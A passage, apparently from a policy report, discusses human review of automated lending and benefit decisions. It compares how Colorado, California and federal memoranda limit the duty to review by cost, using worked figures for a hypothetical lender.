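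Consistency is valuable only if the model is right. If it treats a disputed medical bill as an unpaid debt, it will do so for every applicant who has one, and a reviewer who notices can help them all. The lender can limit favoritism by listing the grounds for an exception in advance and recording the reason for each one. If a reviewer accepts rent receipts as evidence that one applicant pays on time, the lender should accept them from other applicants too.

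A lender can also compare how often reviewers grant appeals from different groups. Suppose two groups each file 750 appeals with similar merits, and reviewers grant 150 from one group and 90 from the other. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap, so the lender should investigate. With 50 appeals from each group, the same rates would give 10 and 6, which could easily be chance. Small lenders would therefore need to pool their records or have a second person check each exception.

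Strict rules do not remove the need for review either. Crenshaw asked Colorado to exclude tools that only apply fixed cutoffs, arguing that they involve no discretion. The software that ended the woman's food assistance also involved no discretion, but it applied the correct income limit to someone else's wages.

### Decisions with no manual version

An opt-out would be impractical where a system does work that no person could do. A bank's software may approve or block a card payment in less than a second, and an agency's software may compare millions of files to find people claiming benefits twice. Nobody could check each payment in time or search the files by hand.

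A person can usually still review a particular result. A bank employee can unblock a card after the customer calls, and a caseworker can check whether two files belong to the same person. A loan officer cannot reproduce a credit model's calculation, but she can decide from pay stubs and bank statements, as loan officers did before the model existed.

Missing evidence is the more serious obstacle. Crenshaw argued that companies with many suppliers may be unable to trace where each piece of data came from. The Chamber raised this as an objection to Colorado's disclosure rules, but it also makes human review harder. If a lender buys a score and can't find out what went into it, its reviewer can't tell whether the score reflects someone else's debts. The lender could solve this by requiring the supplier to provide the evidence, or by letting the reviewer disregard the score.

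When neither a reviewer nor the evidence is available in time, the organization still has to choose a default outcome. It can approve small payments or continue a benefit until someone can review the case. This makes sense when a wrongful refusal would do more harm than a wrongful approval.

### Who decides what is too expensive?

Lawmakers have used different phrases to limit the duty to provide a person, and each responds differently to the cost objection:

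| Limit | Where it applies | Does cost count? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Where practicable" | 2024 federal memorandum, since replaced | Yes | The agency |
| "When appropriate" | 2025 federal memorandum | Not stated | The agency |
| "If technically feasible" | Colorado's 2024 act, never in force | Apparently not | The deployer first, then the Attorney General or a court |
| "To the extent commercially reasonable" | Colorado's 2026 act | Yes | The deployer first, then the Attorney General or a court |
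| No general cost limit | California's ADMT rule | Only through the rule's scope and exceptions | The business first, then the privacy agency, the Attorney General or a court |

"Where practicable" is the easiest of these to interpret loosely. If a federal loan program had the same caseload as the lender, its managers could say that 1,500 reviews were practicable but 10,000 were not, or that neither was. The memorandum set no figure and gave applicants no way to challenge the managers' answer.

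At the other extreme, a literal reading of "technically feasible" would require the lender to pay for a $40 review even on a loan that would earn it $30. The duty would exclude only decisions that have no manual version or no evidence to review.

"Commercially reasonable" allows for a compromise, but the result depends on which figures the lender compares. A $40 review looks unreasonable next to $30 of profit. The whole appeal process, at $60,000, looks affordable if the lender earns $300 on each of the 70,000 loans it approves, because it then takes about 0.3% of $21 million. Colorado's August draft lists harm to the applicant as a factor alongside cost to the company, so a review would not have to make the lender a profit.

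The Attorney General enforces this limit and interprets it under rulemaking powers listed in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Seyfarth, a law firm that advises employers, said the August draft would make review "a staffed, documented process". Records from that process could supply the cost figures that Colorado lacks.

California's rule settles most of the cost question in advance. It exempts smaller businesses and some hiring decisions, and lets other businesses offer appeals instead of opt-outs if opt-outs would be too expensive. A covered business that must offer either cannot refuse a particular review because it costs too much. This is more predictable than Colorado's approach, but it does not protect someone whose landlord is just below the size threshold. Enforcement may also be limited, since Behnke and colleagues expected the agency to spend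 only about $66,000 a year on consumer complaints about all the rules.

A flexible limit also lets a company create its own excuse for not offering human review. One factor in Colorado's August draft was whether qualified reviewers were available. A lender that dismissed its loan officers when it bought the software could truthfully say it had none. The Attorney General could prevent this by treating reviewers as part of the cost of using the software and asking whether the lender could have kept enough of them then.
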